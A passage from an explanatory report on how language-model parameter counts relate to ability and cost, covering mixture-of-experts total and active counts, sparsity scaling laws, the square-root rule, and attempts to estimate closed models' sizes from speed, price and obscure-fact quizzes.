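However, some scores were very low. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, the overtrained model won 1.4% to 0.3% before fine-tuning. Pass@k also counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct, so in practice someone still has to identify the correct one. This is easy for code that comes with tests but hard for medical advice.

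Repeated attempts affect safety measurements in the same way. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a request once in a thousand attempts. A test that asks once will almost certainly miss it, but a user who asks a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting it. Those thousand attempts cost less with a small model.

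## 2023–2026: Mixture-of-experts models and their two parameter counts

Overtraining weakened the link between a model's parameter count and its training compute, and mixture-of-experts models made the count itself ambiguous because they have two. The total count covers every parameter the model stores, and the active count covers only those it uses on each token. The total is often ten or more times the active count. Developers adopted this design widely between 2023 and 2026 because it let them add parameters without adding much computation. The total count determines how much memory the model needs and the active count determines most of its computation, but neither is a reliable guide to ability on its own.

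### How one layer works

In each transformer layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer instead has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Attention usually stays dense. Training determines what each expert does, and the developer does not assign the experts subjects.

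Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, set out the usual steps for one token, which reaches the layer as a list of numbers, x:

1. The router multiplies x by a matrix of weights, which gives one score, s_i, for each expert.
2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and ignores the others.
3. It converts the chosen scores into positive weights that add up to 1: g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j), where the sum covers only the chosen experts.
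4. The chosen experts process x, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights: y = Σ g_i × FFN_i(x).

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0 for a token, and k, the number of experts used per token, is 2. The router picks the first and third experts, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer doesn't run the second and fourth. Raschka, who writes guides to language models, points out that two tokens in the same sentence can use different experts.

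Each token trains only the experts that processed it. An expert that the router picks often improves, so the router picks it even more, and other experts can end up almost unused. To prevent this, developers usually add a penalty to the loss that grows as tokens are spread less evenly across the experts. Nakamura and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 0.01 and added a second penalty, with a weight of 0.001, to keep the router's scores from becoming too large. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, instead added an adjustable bias to each expert's score before choosing the top k, so that raising a neglected expert's bias sends it more tokens.

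### Total parameters, active parameters and sparsity

The total parameter count, N_total, covers everything the model stores. The active count, N_active, covers the experts that process one token plus the parts that every token uses, such as attention. Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, give approximate formulas for both, leaving out embeddings:

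N_total ≈ layers × width² × (4 + 3 × experts / g)

N_active ≈ layers × width² × (4 + 3 × k / g)

The 4 stands for the attention matrices, and the 3 for the three matrices in each expert. The quantity g is the model's width divided by the inner width of one expert, so a higher g means smaller experts.

One of their models has 18 layers, a width of 1,024, g = 4 and 128 experts per layer, of which each token uses 8. Layers × width² is 18.9 million. The bracketed term is 100 in the formula for total parameters and 10 in the formula for active parameters, so the model has about 1.89 billion total parameters and 189 million active ones.

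Sparsity describes how much of the model stays idle, but researchers define it in several ways. It can mean the share of idle experts, which is 93.75% for this model, or the share of idle parameters, which is 90% because the attention parameters are always active. Liew and colleagues use the ratio of all experts to chosen experts, which is 16.

*Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how to configure these models, defines sparsity using only the feed-forward networks. It is their total parameters divided by their active parameters, which for this model is also 16.

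### From 2017 to DeepSeek-V3

The idea of combining several expert networks dates from 1991. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues applied it to large language models with a router that chose only a few experts for each input. The Switch Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2021, simplified this to one expert per token and had more than a trillion parameters. That was several times as many as GPT-3, but each token used only a fraction of them, so parameter count was already a poor way to compare models of different designs. However, the best-known models of the time were dense.

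Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023, made the two counts familiar to many users. Its name suggests 8 × 7 = 56 billion parameters, but it has 46.7 billion, because only the feed-forward networks come in eight copies. According to General Compute, a company that runs models for customers, each of the 32 layers has eight experts of 176 million parameters, or about 45 billion in all, and attention and embeddings account for the rest. Each token uses two experts per layer, or 11.3 billion parameters, and the shared parts bring the active count to about 12.9 billion. In an online guide to the design, danielxmed compares this with Llama 2 70B, a dense model that uses more than five times as many parameters on each token.

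Later models had more experts and used a smaller share of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion total parameters, of which 37 billion (5.5%) are active. In Raschka's list of open models, the active share is about 9% for GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters, and 8% for Sarvam 30B. Some open models of 2026 have more than a trillion total parameters.

The two counts can move in opposite directions from one generation to the next. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) compares Qwen3-235B-A22B with its successor, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Both are from the Chinese company Alibaba, and their names give the total count followed by the active count. The successor is 69% larger by total count and 23% smaller by active count. If a harmful behaviour were more frequent in the newer model, it would appear to rise with size when graphed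 against total parameters and fall when graphed against active ones. Safety researchers therefore have to choose a count before drawing a trend, as they did when they plotted OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by its total.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a dense model trained on about as much text as DeepSeek-V3. For a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate of training compute becomes C ≈ 6 × N_active × D, because each token uses only the active parameters. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that this estimate was close to a detailed count of operations at every level of sparsity.

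| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Operations per token in use | 7.4 × 10^10 | 8.1 × 10^11 |
| Memory for the parameters at 16 bits each | 1,342 GB | 810 GB |
| Training tokens per total parameter | 22 | 39 |
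| Training tokens per active parameter | 400 | 39 |

DeepSeek-V3 has 1.7 times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but only one-eleventh as many active parameters, and it took about a twelfth of the compute to train. Using its total count in the old formula for training compute, 6ND, gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and more than the figure for Llama.

The ratio of training tokens to parameters also has two values now. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on close to the 20 tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla rule recommends if all parameters are counted, but on 20 times the recommended number if only active parameters are. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the rule from dense models, so it does not settle which count to use.

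The cost of running a sparse model depends on both counts. Computation follows the active parameters, but chips also spend time reading parameters from memory, and they usually process tokens from many users together. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the number of experts that a batch of b tokens is expected to use in one layer:

experts in use = n × (1 − (1 − k/n)^b)

Here n is the number of experts in the layer and k the number each token uses. With 128 experts and 8 per token, a batch of 16 tokens uses about 82 experts, and a batch of 64 uses about 126. Large batches therefore require the chips to read nearly the whole model, although they can spread that work over many tokens. Epoch AI concludes that a mixture-of-experts model is cheaper to run than a dense model with the same total count, but more expensive than one with the same active count. *Mixture-of-Experts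 Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers* (2026) likewise found that, among models that search collections of documents, sparse models ran more slowly than dense models with similar active counts, though they gave better results.

### A scaling law that includes sparsity

Abnar and colleagues, who worked at Apple, added two terms for sparsity to the Chinchilla formula. They trained models in which between 0% and 98% of the experts were idle, with budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP, and fitted this formula:

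L(N, D, S) = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ N^γ) + e

N is the total parameter count, and S is the share of idle experts. The fitted values are a = 16,612.5, b = 5,455.67, c = 0.4598, d = 17.26, e = 0.94, α = 0.5962, β = 0.3954, λ = −0.1666, δ = 0.1603 and γ = 0.1595.

- The first term, a/N^α, is the loss from having too few total parameters. It falls quickly as N grows and is small for all but the smallest models.
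- The second, b/D^β, is the loss from having too little text, as in the Chinchilla formula.
- The third, c/(1−S)^λ, depends only on sparsity. Because λ is negative, it shrinks as the model becomes sparser, from 0.46 for a dense model to 0.24 at 98% sparsity.
- The fourth, d/((1−S)^δ N^γ), is close to a penalty for having too few active parameters. The exponents δ and γ are almost equal, so the term is roughly 17.26 / ((1−S)N)^0.16, and (1−S)N is a rough estimate of the active count.
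- The constant e is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text.

For a fixed total count, making a model sparser lowers the third term and raises the fourth. With (1−S)N as the active count, the formula gives the following losses for a dense model and three sparse ones.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Text term | Sparsity term | Active-parameter term | Predicted loss |
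|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.351 | 0.460 | 0.567 | 2.365 |
| 2 billion | 0.2 billion | 40 billion | 0.351 | 0.313 | 0.820 | 2.471 |
| 2 billion | 0.2 billion | 400 billion | 0.141 | 0.313 | 0.820 | 2.262 |
| 20 billion | 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.351 | 0.313 | 0.568 | 2.184 |

The second model has the same total parameter count and training text as the dense model but a higher loss, since it does only a tenth of the computation. The third uses the saved compute to train on ten times as much text. It matches the dense model in total parameters and training compute but has a lower loss. The fourth matches the dense model in active parameters, training text and compute. It has the lowest loss of all but needs ten times as much memory.

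Other experiments support the comparison between the first and third models. *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs* (2025) reports that a sparse model can outperform a dense one with the same total size and training compute if its share of active parameters is well chosen. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), drawing on more than 280 experiments, finds that mixture-of-experts models can use memory more efficiently than dense ones, contrary to the usual view.

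When Abnar and colleagues fixed only the compute budget, sparser models always did better. As sparsity increased, the best total parameter count rose and the best active count fell. When they also fixed the total count, performance peaked at a certain level of sparsity, which was higher for larger models. Up to about 500 million total parameters, dense models were best at most compute budgets.

The formula accounts for 99% of the variation in loss among the models used to fit it, but 68% among models with 98% sparsity, which Abnar and colleagues had held back as a test. It also gives doubtful results at large sizes. For 100 billion total parameters, it predicts that a model with 90% of its experts idle has a slightly lower loss than a dense model trained on the same text, despite doing a tenth of the computation. None of the models used to fit the formula was trained with nearly as much computation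 as such a dense model would need.

Sarkar and colleagues fitted a new law to models with up to 79 billion total parameters. They too found that, for a fixed compute budget, loss kept falling up to the highest sparsity they covered, 98.5%. They found a best sparsity below that maximum only when they fixed the hardware and training time instead. Very sparse models use chips less efficiently, partly because the chips have to send tokens to experts on other chips. On four servers running for five days, a less sparse model would reach a loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest.

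Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, disagreed about the effect of sparsity on loss. From 446 experiments, they derived a law with separate terms for the two counts, the core of which is

L = a/N_total^α + b/D^β + c/N_active^α + h × N_active/N_total + ε

The third term falls as the active count grows, and the fourth rises. They attribute the rise to having made the experts larger and fewer to keep the total fixed, which left the router fewer combinations to choose from. By this law, the best active share is 43% for a model with 20 billion total parameters and 20% for one with a trillion. Allowing for cost lowers it to between 5% and 9%, a range that includes DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.5. But the largest model in their experiments had only 9 billion parameters, so the figure for a trillion is a long extrapolation.

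The two groups disagree partly because they held different things fixed. Abnar and colleagues fixed the compute, so a sparser model could train on more text. Zhao and colleagues fixed the amount of text and varied the active parameter count, so a sparser model used less compute.

### Total parameters predict loss better than reasoning

Liew and colleagues tested directly which count is the better predictor of loss. They trained mixture-of-experts models with between 30 million and 3 billion parameters on the same number of tokens, then fitted the loss to each count. The total count accounted for 92.6% of the variation (R² = 0.926), and the active count for 64.1%. Combining the total count with the ratio of all experts to chosen experts raised the figure to 98.3%. Their preferred formula separates the number of experts, n, from the number chosen, k:

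L ∝ N_total^−0.052 × n^0.023 × k^−0.018

Doubling the total parameter count lowers the loss by about 3.5%, and doubling the number of chosen experts lowers it by about 1.2%. Adding experts without increasing the total parameter count raises the loss slightly, because the rest of the model has to shrink to make room.

These figures apply to small models with a similar design. R² also depends on how widely each count varies in the sample, so a different set of models could narrow the gap between 0.926 and 0.641. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more active parameters used more compute, and the comparison does not hold compute constant.

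*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) proved upper limits on a sparse model's error that depend mainly on its active parameters, with an extra term for the number of possible routes. This is consistent with Liew and colleagues' findings, because the limits describe the worst case and real models can do much better.

However, a low loss does not guarantee good reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues trained many models on the same 125 billion tokens, varying the width, the number of experts per layer (8 to 256) and the number chosen (2 to 16). They measured memorisation with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage. For reasoning, they used GSM8K and GSM-Plus, two sets of school mathematics problems.

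Adding experts while keeping everything else fixed raised the total count, steadily lowered the training loss and improved scores on memorisation tests. Scores on mathematics problems also rose at first, but beyond a certain number of experts they stopped improving and sometimes fell, even though the loss was still going down. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token were better at mathematics. Sparser models did better at mathematics when the active count was low, and denser models did better when it was high.

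Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. Reasoning may need more computation per token, which only active parameters provide. It may also need more training per parameter, which falls when experts are added but the amount of training text stays the same. Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, whereas memorisation kept improving as that ratio fell.

They ruled out several other causes. The pattern remained when they removed GSM8K problems and imitations of them from the training text, and it also appeared in programming tests. Reinforcement learning and taking the most common of 128 answers both raised mathematics scores, but neither removed the decline. Using more experts per token only after training did not help either.

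Abnar and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect. Sparse and dense models with the same loss did about equally well on most tests, but the dense models did better on reading comprehension. Abnar and colleagues were more hopeful that extra computation when the model is used could close this gap, because a sparse Qwen1.5 model gained more from writing out longer reasoning than dense models with a similar active parameter count would have. However, they tested this on only one sparse model, whereas Nakamura and colleagues compared many trained on the same text.

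The results for mathematics may not carry over to the largest models, which train on over a hundred times more text. Nakamura and colleagues expect that more text would favour sparser models, even for reasoning. HellaSwag is also an imperfect test of memorisation, since choosing a sensible continuation takes some common sense. But the main finding is that the same added parameters improved one ability and harmed another, which is hard to reconcile with a single measure of size.

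### The square-root rule

Users of open models often convert the two counts into one with an informal rule:

equivalent dense size = √(N_total × N_active)

By this rule, DeepSeek-V3 is equivalent to a dense model with 158 billion parameters. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a similar formula, which counts shared parameters in full and multiplies the expert parameters by √(k/n), the square root of the share of experts in use. If nearly all parameters are in the experts, N_active is about N_total × k/n, and the two formulas give about the same result. The paper justifies its formula by the intuition that extra experts add capacity, but less than their parameter count suggests.

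The rule appears to underrate sparse models, judging by the fitted laws. If a model uses one in 16 of its experts and has almost no other parameters, the rule divides its total count by √16 = 4. In the formula from Liew and colleagues, making a model 16 times sparser raises the loss as much as dividing its total count by 2.6 if k falls, or by 3.4 if n rises. The gap is larger in the formula from Abnar and colleagues. For a model with 20 billion total and 2 billion active parameters, the rule gives 6.3 billion, but the dense model with the same predicted loss on the same text has about 13 billion.

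Gemma 4, a family of open models that Google released in 2026, provides similar evidence because it includes both mixture-of-experts and dense models. Its 26B A4B model has 25.2 billion total parameters and 3.8 billion active ones, so the rule treats it as equivalent to a dense model with 9.8 billion. In Google DeepMind's model card, it still beats the dense 12B model on 13 of the 14 benchmarks on which both were tested.

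| Benchmark | Gemma 4 12B (dense) | Gemma 4 26B A4B | Gemma 4 31B (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro: exam questions | 77.2% | 82.6% | 85.2% |
| AIME 2026: competition mathematics | 77.5% | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| LiveCodeBench v6: programming | 72.0% | 77.1% | 80.0% |
| Tau2: tasks that require tools | 69.0% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| MRCR v2: finding details in long text | 43.4% | 44.1% | 66.4% |

The sparse model's position between the two dense ones varies by task. It almost matches the 31B model in competition mathematics but is close to the 12B model at using tools and finding details in long text, so no single equivalent size fits all five rows. The high mathematics score also shows that a model with few active parameters and modern post-training is not necessarily weak at reasoning.

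In *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg (2025) noticed a similar result in the Qwen3 family, where the dense 32B model was only slightly better than the sparse 30B-A3B. The rule gives the sparse model a dense equivalent of about 9.5 billion parameters. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the fitted laws, because models in the same family can differ in their training text and post-training, but they also suggest that the rule tends to underestimate sparse models. The rule is further off for factual recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that a sparse model recalls about as much as a dense one with the same total parameter count.

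### Other designs with more than one count

The smallest Gemma 4 models are dense, yet they also have two parameter counts. Google DeepMind lists E2B (the E stands for "effective") at 2.3 billion effective parameters and 5.1 billion with embeddings, and E4B at 4.5 billion and 8 billion. An ordinary model looks up each token in an embedding table once, before the first layer. E2B and E4B also have a smaller table for every layer, which supplies extra numbers for the token at that layer.

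E2B can be plotted at either 2.3 billion or 5.1 billion parameters, depending on whether its per-layer tables are counted. It has 35 layers and a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, so these tables have about 9.2 million entries. The 2.8 billion parameters separating the two counts work out at roughly 300 per entry. For each token, the model reads only one entry from each table, so the tables take up storage but need almost no computation. In its *Gemma 4* announcement, Google calls E2B and E4B "Effective 2B" and "Effective 4B".

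An n-gram table extends this idea by having entries for sequences of two or more tokens instead of single tokens. A vocabulary of 262,000 tokens allows nearly 69 billion pairs, so designers usually make many sequences share an entry. A larger table can add billions of parameters to the total while hardly changing the computation per token.

Reusing layers makes the parameter count understate how much computation a model does, whereas the total count of a mixture-of-experts model overstates it. A model with a billion parameters that passes each token through the same layers four times does about as much computation as a dense model with 4 billion parameters that uses each layer once. Abnar and colleagues describe this kind of sharing as negative sparsity and leave the study of how it scales to future work.

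The memory a model needs depends on the precision of its parameters as well as their number. Developers usually train and release parameters as 16-bit numbers, and users often round them to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantization. The 31B Gemma 4 model has 30.7 billion parameters, which take up about 61 GB at 16 bits and 15 GB at 4 bits. Google says that the full-precision version fits on one 80 GB data-centre chip and that quantized versions run on consumer graphics cards. Rounding discards some information, so a quantized model can behave differently from the original even though both have the same number of parameters.

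## 2023–2026: Undisclosed sizes, and what the count still measures

While open models were gaining a second parameter count, developers of the leading closed models stopped publishing any. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size when it released the model in March 2023, and its main rivals also kept the sizes of their best models secret. Outsiders had to estimate them, first from how fast and cheaply the models ran, and later from how many obscure factual questions they answered correctly. Developers of open models kept publishing their counts, the largest of which passed two trillion in 2026. Total parameter count is a fair guide to how many facts a model can store, but a poor guide to how well it writes code.

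### Size estimates from speed and price

In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as GPT-3. OpenAI had not published that figure. Erdil argued that the leading models had since shrunk by a factor of about ten.

Part of the evidence came from open models. The best ones at the end of 2024, Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B, both did better than the original GPT-4 on a range of benchmarks. For closed models, Erdil, then at Epoch AI, relied on speed and price. To generate a token, a chip has to read the parameters in use from memory and calculate with them, so a smaller model of the same design runs faster and costs less per token.

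| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 100–150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's size from its speed and price. The original GPT-4 had cost $60 per million output tokens, and GPT-4o was faster and cheaper. Erdil used Epoch's model of the cost of running GPT-4, and hypothetical smaller versions of it, on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 per chip per hour. He looked for the version that could match GPT-4o's speed and price with a plausible profit margin. It was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or roughly 200 billion parameters, though Erdil warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. He guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 400 billion.

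The method treats GPT-4o as a scaled-down copy of GPT-4, with the same share of its parameters active. That assumption is a bigger weakness now than it was then. Speed and price depend heavily on active parameters, so if OpenAI had also made GPT-4o sparser, with a smaller share active, the model could have had far more than 200 billion total parameters and still run as fast. DeepSeek-V3, which came out the same month as Erdil's article, is sparse in this way.

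Erdil gave four causes for the shrinkage:

- Demand grew very quickly after ChatGPT and GPT-4, so developers turned to small models that are cheap to run. They made these more capable by overtraining and by distillation, which means training a small model to match a large one. Erdil thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way.
- The Chinchilla rule, which favours smaller models, replaced the one from Kaplan and colleagues.
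- Models began to write out long reasoning before answering. If a model generates ten tokens of working for every token the user sees, speed becomes more valuable.
- Developers began to train on text that models had generated. They could spend more compute on producing better text instead of on a larger model.

Erdil didn't expect the shrinkage to last, because the switch to the Chinchilla rule could happen only once and demand was unlikely to jump so fast again. Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

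### Open models pass two trillion parameters

Open models did get much larger. *Kimi K3* (2026), a technical paper on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports 2.8 trillion total parameters, with 16 of 896 experts used for each token. Quartz (2026) reported that Qwen3.8-Max would be Alibaba's first open model on such a scale. Stanciuc (2026) reported that the French company Mistral had released open weights for Large 4, a model with 1 trillion parameters.

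| Model | Announced or released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 5.2% |

Kimi K3's parameters would fill 5,600 GB of memory at 16 bits each. The published parameter count is therefore useful to anyone who wants to run the model, but it is a poor guide to how these models rank. In Mistral's own chart of results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming work at a command line, Mistral Large 4 scores 41% and Kimi K3 scores 21%, although Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many total parameters and twice as many active ones. A preview of Mistral Large 4 had scored 28% three weeks before the release. Mistral gained the other 13 points through further reinforcement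 learning, without changing the parameter count.

The parameter counts published for open models also can't be used to infer the size of closed ones. Moonshot AI conceded in its *Kimi K3* announcement that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Those two could be larger than Kimi K3, or smaller and better trained.

### 27 billion parameters against 397 billion

Alibaba has also continued to release small models. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* covers a Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion parameters as well as the one with 2.4 trillion. An earlier 27-billion-parameter model shows more clearly what the extra parameters are for, because Alibaba published its scores next to those of a much larger predecessor.

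Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* announcement, from April 2026, introduced a dense model that beat Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on every major coding benchmark with about a fifteenth of its total parameters. Alibaba had released the larger model two months earlier. The announcement focuses on the coding scores, but the full results are in the model card, which is copied on QXA's *Qwen3.6-27B* page on Hugging Face. The card also has scores for Qwen3.5-27B, an older model of the same size.

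| Test | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing bugs in real software | 75.0 | 77.2 | 76.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro: harder problems of the same kind | 51.2 | 53.5 | 50.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0: work at a command line | 41.6 | 59.3 | 52.5 |
| SkillsBench: varied tasks for agents | 27.2 | 48.2 | 30.0 |
| MMLU-Pro: exam questions | 86.1 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
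| MMLU-Redux: exam questions | 93.2 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| SuperGPQA: graduate-level questions | 65.6 | 66.0 | 70.4 |
| C-Eval: exam questions in Chinese | 90.5 | 91.4 | 93.0 |
| SimpleVQA: short factual questions about images | 56.0 | 56.1 | 67.1 |

The larger model still leads on all four tests that Alibaba lists under knowledge, which include MMLU-Pro and C-Eval. Three of the gaps are under two points, but scores on those tests are already high, and a model can reason its way to some of the answers. The fourth gap, on SuperGPQA, is 4.4 points. The gap is 11 points on SimpleVQA, a test outside that group where reasoning is less help in finding the answer.

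Alibaba changed its training recipe between its February and April models, both of which have 27 billion parameters. The changes raised the Terminal-Bench score by almost 18 points and the SkillsBench score by 21, but none of the knowledge scores rose by as much as one point.

The coding result warrants some caution. Alibaba ran the tests itself, partly with its own software for turning the model into an agent, and a one-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is about five problems out of 500. The "small" model also does more computation per token, since it uses all 27 billion of its parameters while the large one uses 17 billion. But active parameters cannot fully explain the small model's lead, because Qwen3.5-27B had just as many and scored 11 points below the large model on Terminal-Bench.

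Another developer's results support this. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 375 billion total and 23 billion active parameters that ranked first or second among open models on most agent and coding tests. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, it scored far below the best open model and below all three closed models in the comparison. It also trailed on advanced scientific problems, so factual recall was not its only weakness. Yet it ranked second among open models at avoiding false answers. How often a model declines to answer when it lacks the relevant fact depends much more on its training than on how many facts it can recall.

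### How many facts fit in a model

A model would be expected to need parameters for facts because it can't work out something like the year a particular museum opened from anything else, so it has to store each such fact separately. A rule such as long multiplication takes a limited amount of space, however many cases it covers.

Information theory puts a figure on this. If the year could be any of about 500, it takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, to specify which. A model that knows F such facts, at b bits each, and can store c bits in each parameter needs at least

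N ≥ F × b / c

parameters. Bojie Li, the chief scientist of the company Pine AI, cites two measurements of c in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Allen-Zhu and Li (a different Li) trained models on invented facts and arrived at about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues, with another method, found about 3.6. At 2 bits, a year needs at least four or five parameters, and Qwen3.6-27B can hold no more than 54 billion bits, or just under 7 GB. For mixture-of-experts models, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated a lower figure of 1.4 bits per parameter, which would still give the 397-billion-parameter model about ten times the capacity of the small one.

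The formula gives only a minimum. Even a large model will store little about a subject that its training text hardly mentions, and the text has to include the particular fact, not just the name. For the best-known institutions and places in Li's questions, models gave the correct name 73% of the time but the correct founding year only 47% of the time, presumably because most pages that mention a famous bridge omit the year it opened.

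Capacity also depends more on total parameters than on active ones. Earlier research suggests that transformers store facts largely in their feed-forward networks, and a mixture-of-experts model has many of these networks. An expert that is idle for one token still stores what it has learned, and the router can select it for another.

### Estimating hidden sizes from obscure facts

Li used the capacity argument in reverse. If the number of facts a model knows sets a lower limit on its size, then a quiz on obscure facts should give an estimate of its size. The quiz requires only the ability to ask the model questions.

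The quiz has 1,400 questions in seven difficulty tiers. GPT-5 wrote many of the easy ones, such as who composed the ballet *Giselle*. The hard ones come from Wikidata, a public database, and from records of computer scientists. One asks for a named scientist's research field, along with a paper, co-author or institution connected with them. Li sorted the questions using six "landmark" models, from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, or into the seventh if none did.

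Within a tier, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as models grow. It stays low until a model is large enough to have stored facts of that obscurity, then rises, then levels off. The rise comes at a larger size in each successive tier, so the average over all seven is close to a straight line when size is on a logarithmic scale. For 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the line is approximately

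accuracy = 0.24 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N in billions)

A tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points. The fit accounts for 91% of the variation (R² = 0.91), even though the models come from 19 developers with very different recipes. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, R² was 0.67 for total parameters and 0.41 for active parameters.

Li's method of choosing questions makes the fit look somewhat better than it is. Li dropped any question that a smaller landmark model got right and a larger one got wrong, about 15% of the candidates, so accuracy was bound to rise with size among the landmarks. Five of the six landmarks are also among the 93 models, but the other 88 played no part in the selection and also follow the line.

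One can estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy using the line, but small errors in accuracy become large errors in size. One extra percentage point of accuracy raises the estimate by about 16%, and five points double it. When Li predicted each open model's size from a line fitted to the other 92, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual size. Some were far off. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, was estimated at about 490 billion.

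The first version of the paper, in April 2026, had nonetheless estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread widely online. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis in their post *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026) and found two main faults.

One concerned the scoring, which then gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. According to the paper, a model's score on a tier could go below zero, but the code replaced every negative score with zero. This mostly helped small models, which often guess on hard questions. Removing this floor lowered the average score from about 0.05 to −0.39 for models with fewer than a billion parameters, but only from 0.57 to 0.51 for models with more than 500 billion. Because this widened the gap between small and large models, an extra 0.1 in score multiplied the estimated size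 by 2.3 instead of 4.8.

They also found fault with the questions and flagged 131 as ambiguous or wrong. Many of the researchers in the questions shared a name with another established researcher. For a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence took the large change as a sign that the method was too sensitive to produce a reliable number, and did not offer the new estimate as the true size. Li then revised the paper, removing 89 doubtful questions and ending the penalty for wrong answers, which made the floor irrelevant.

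| Analysis | Score for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | Questions | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | −1 | yes | 1,400 | 9.7 trillion |
| Benjamin and Lawrence | −1 | no | 1,269 | 1.5 trillion |
| Li, revised version | 0 | no effect | 1,311 | 4.7 trillion (90% band: 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) |

The revised band spans a factor of ten, and even that may be too narrow, because only a handful of open models with a trillion or more parameters were available to fit the top of the line. The general findings held up much better than the individual estimates. Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed that recall rises with the logarithm of size and that total parameters predict it better than active ones. They thought the contrast between 0.67 and 0.41 (0.79 and 0.51 in the first version) overstated the difference, because the active counts all fall within a narrow range. But they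 also found that a sparse model with 600 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones recalls about as much as a dense model with 600 billion parameters, and far more than a dense model with 37 billion would.

Safety training can also make these estimates too low, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. On Li's revised line, the estimate for Claude Opus falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 538 billion in 4.7 and 236 billion in 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats the figures as lower limits. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Because refusals lower the estimates, a plot of closed models' refusals against their estimated sizes would make smaller models appear to refuse more.

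### Erdil's forecasts so far

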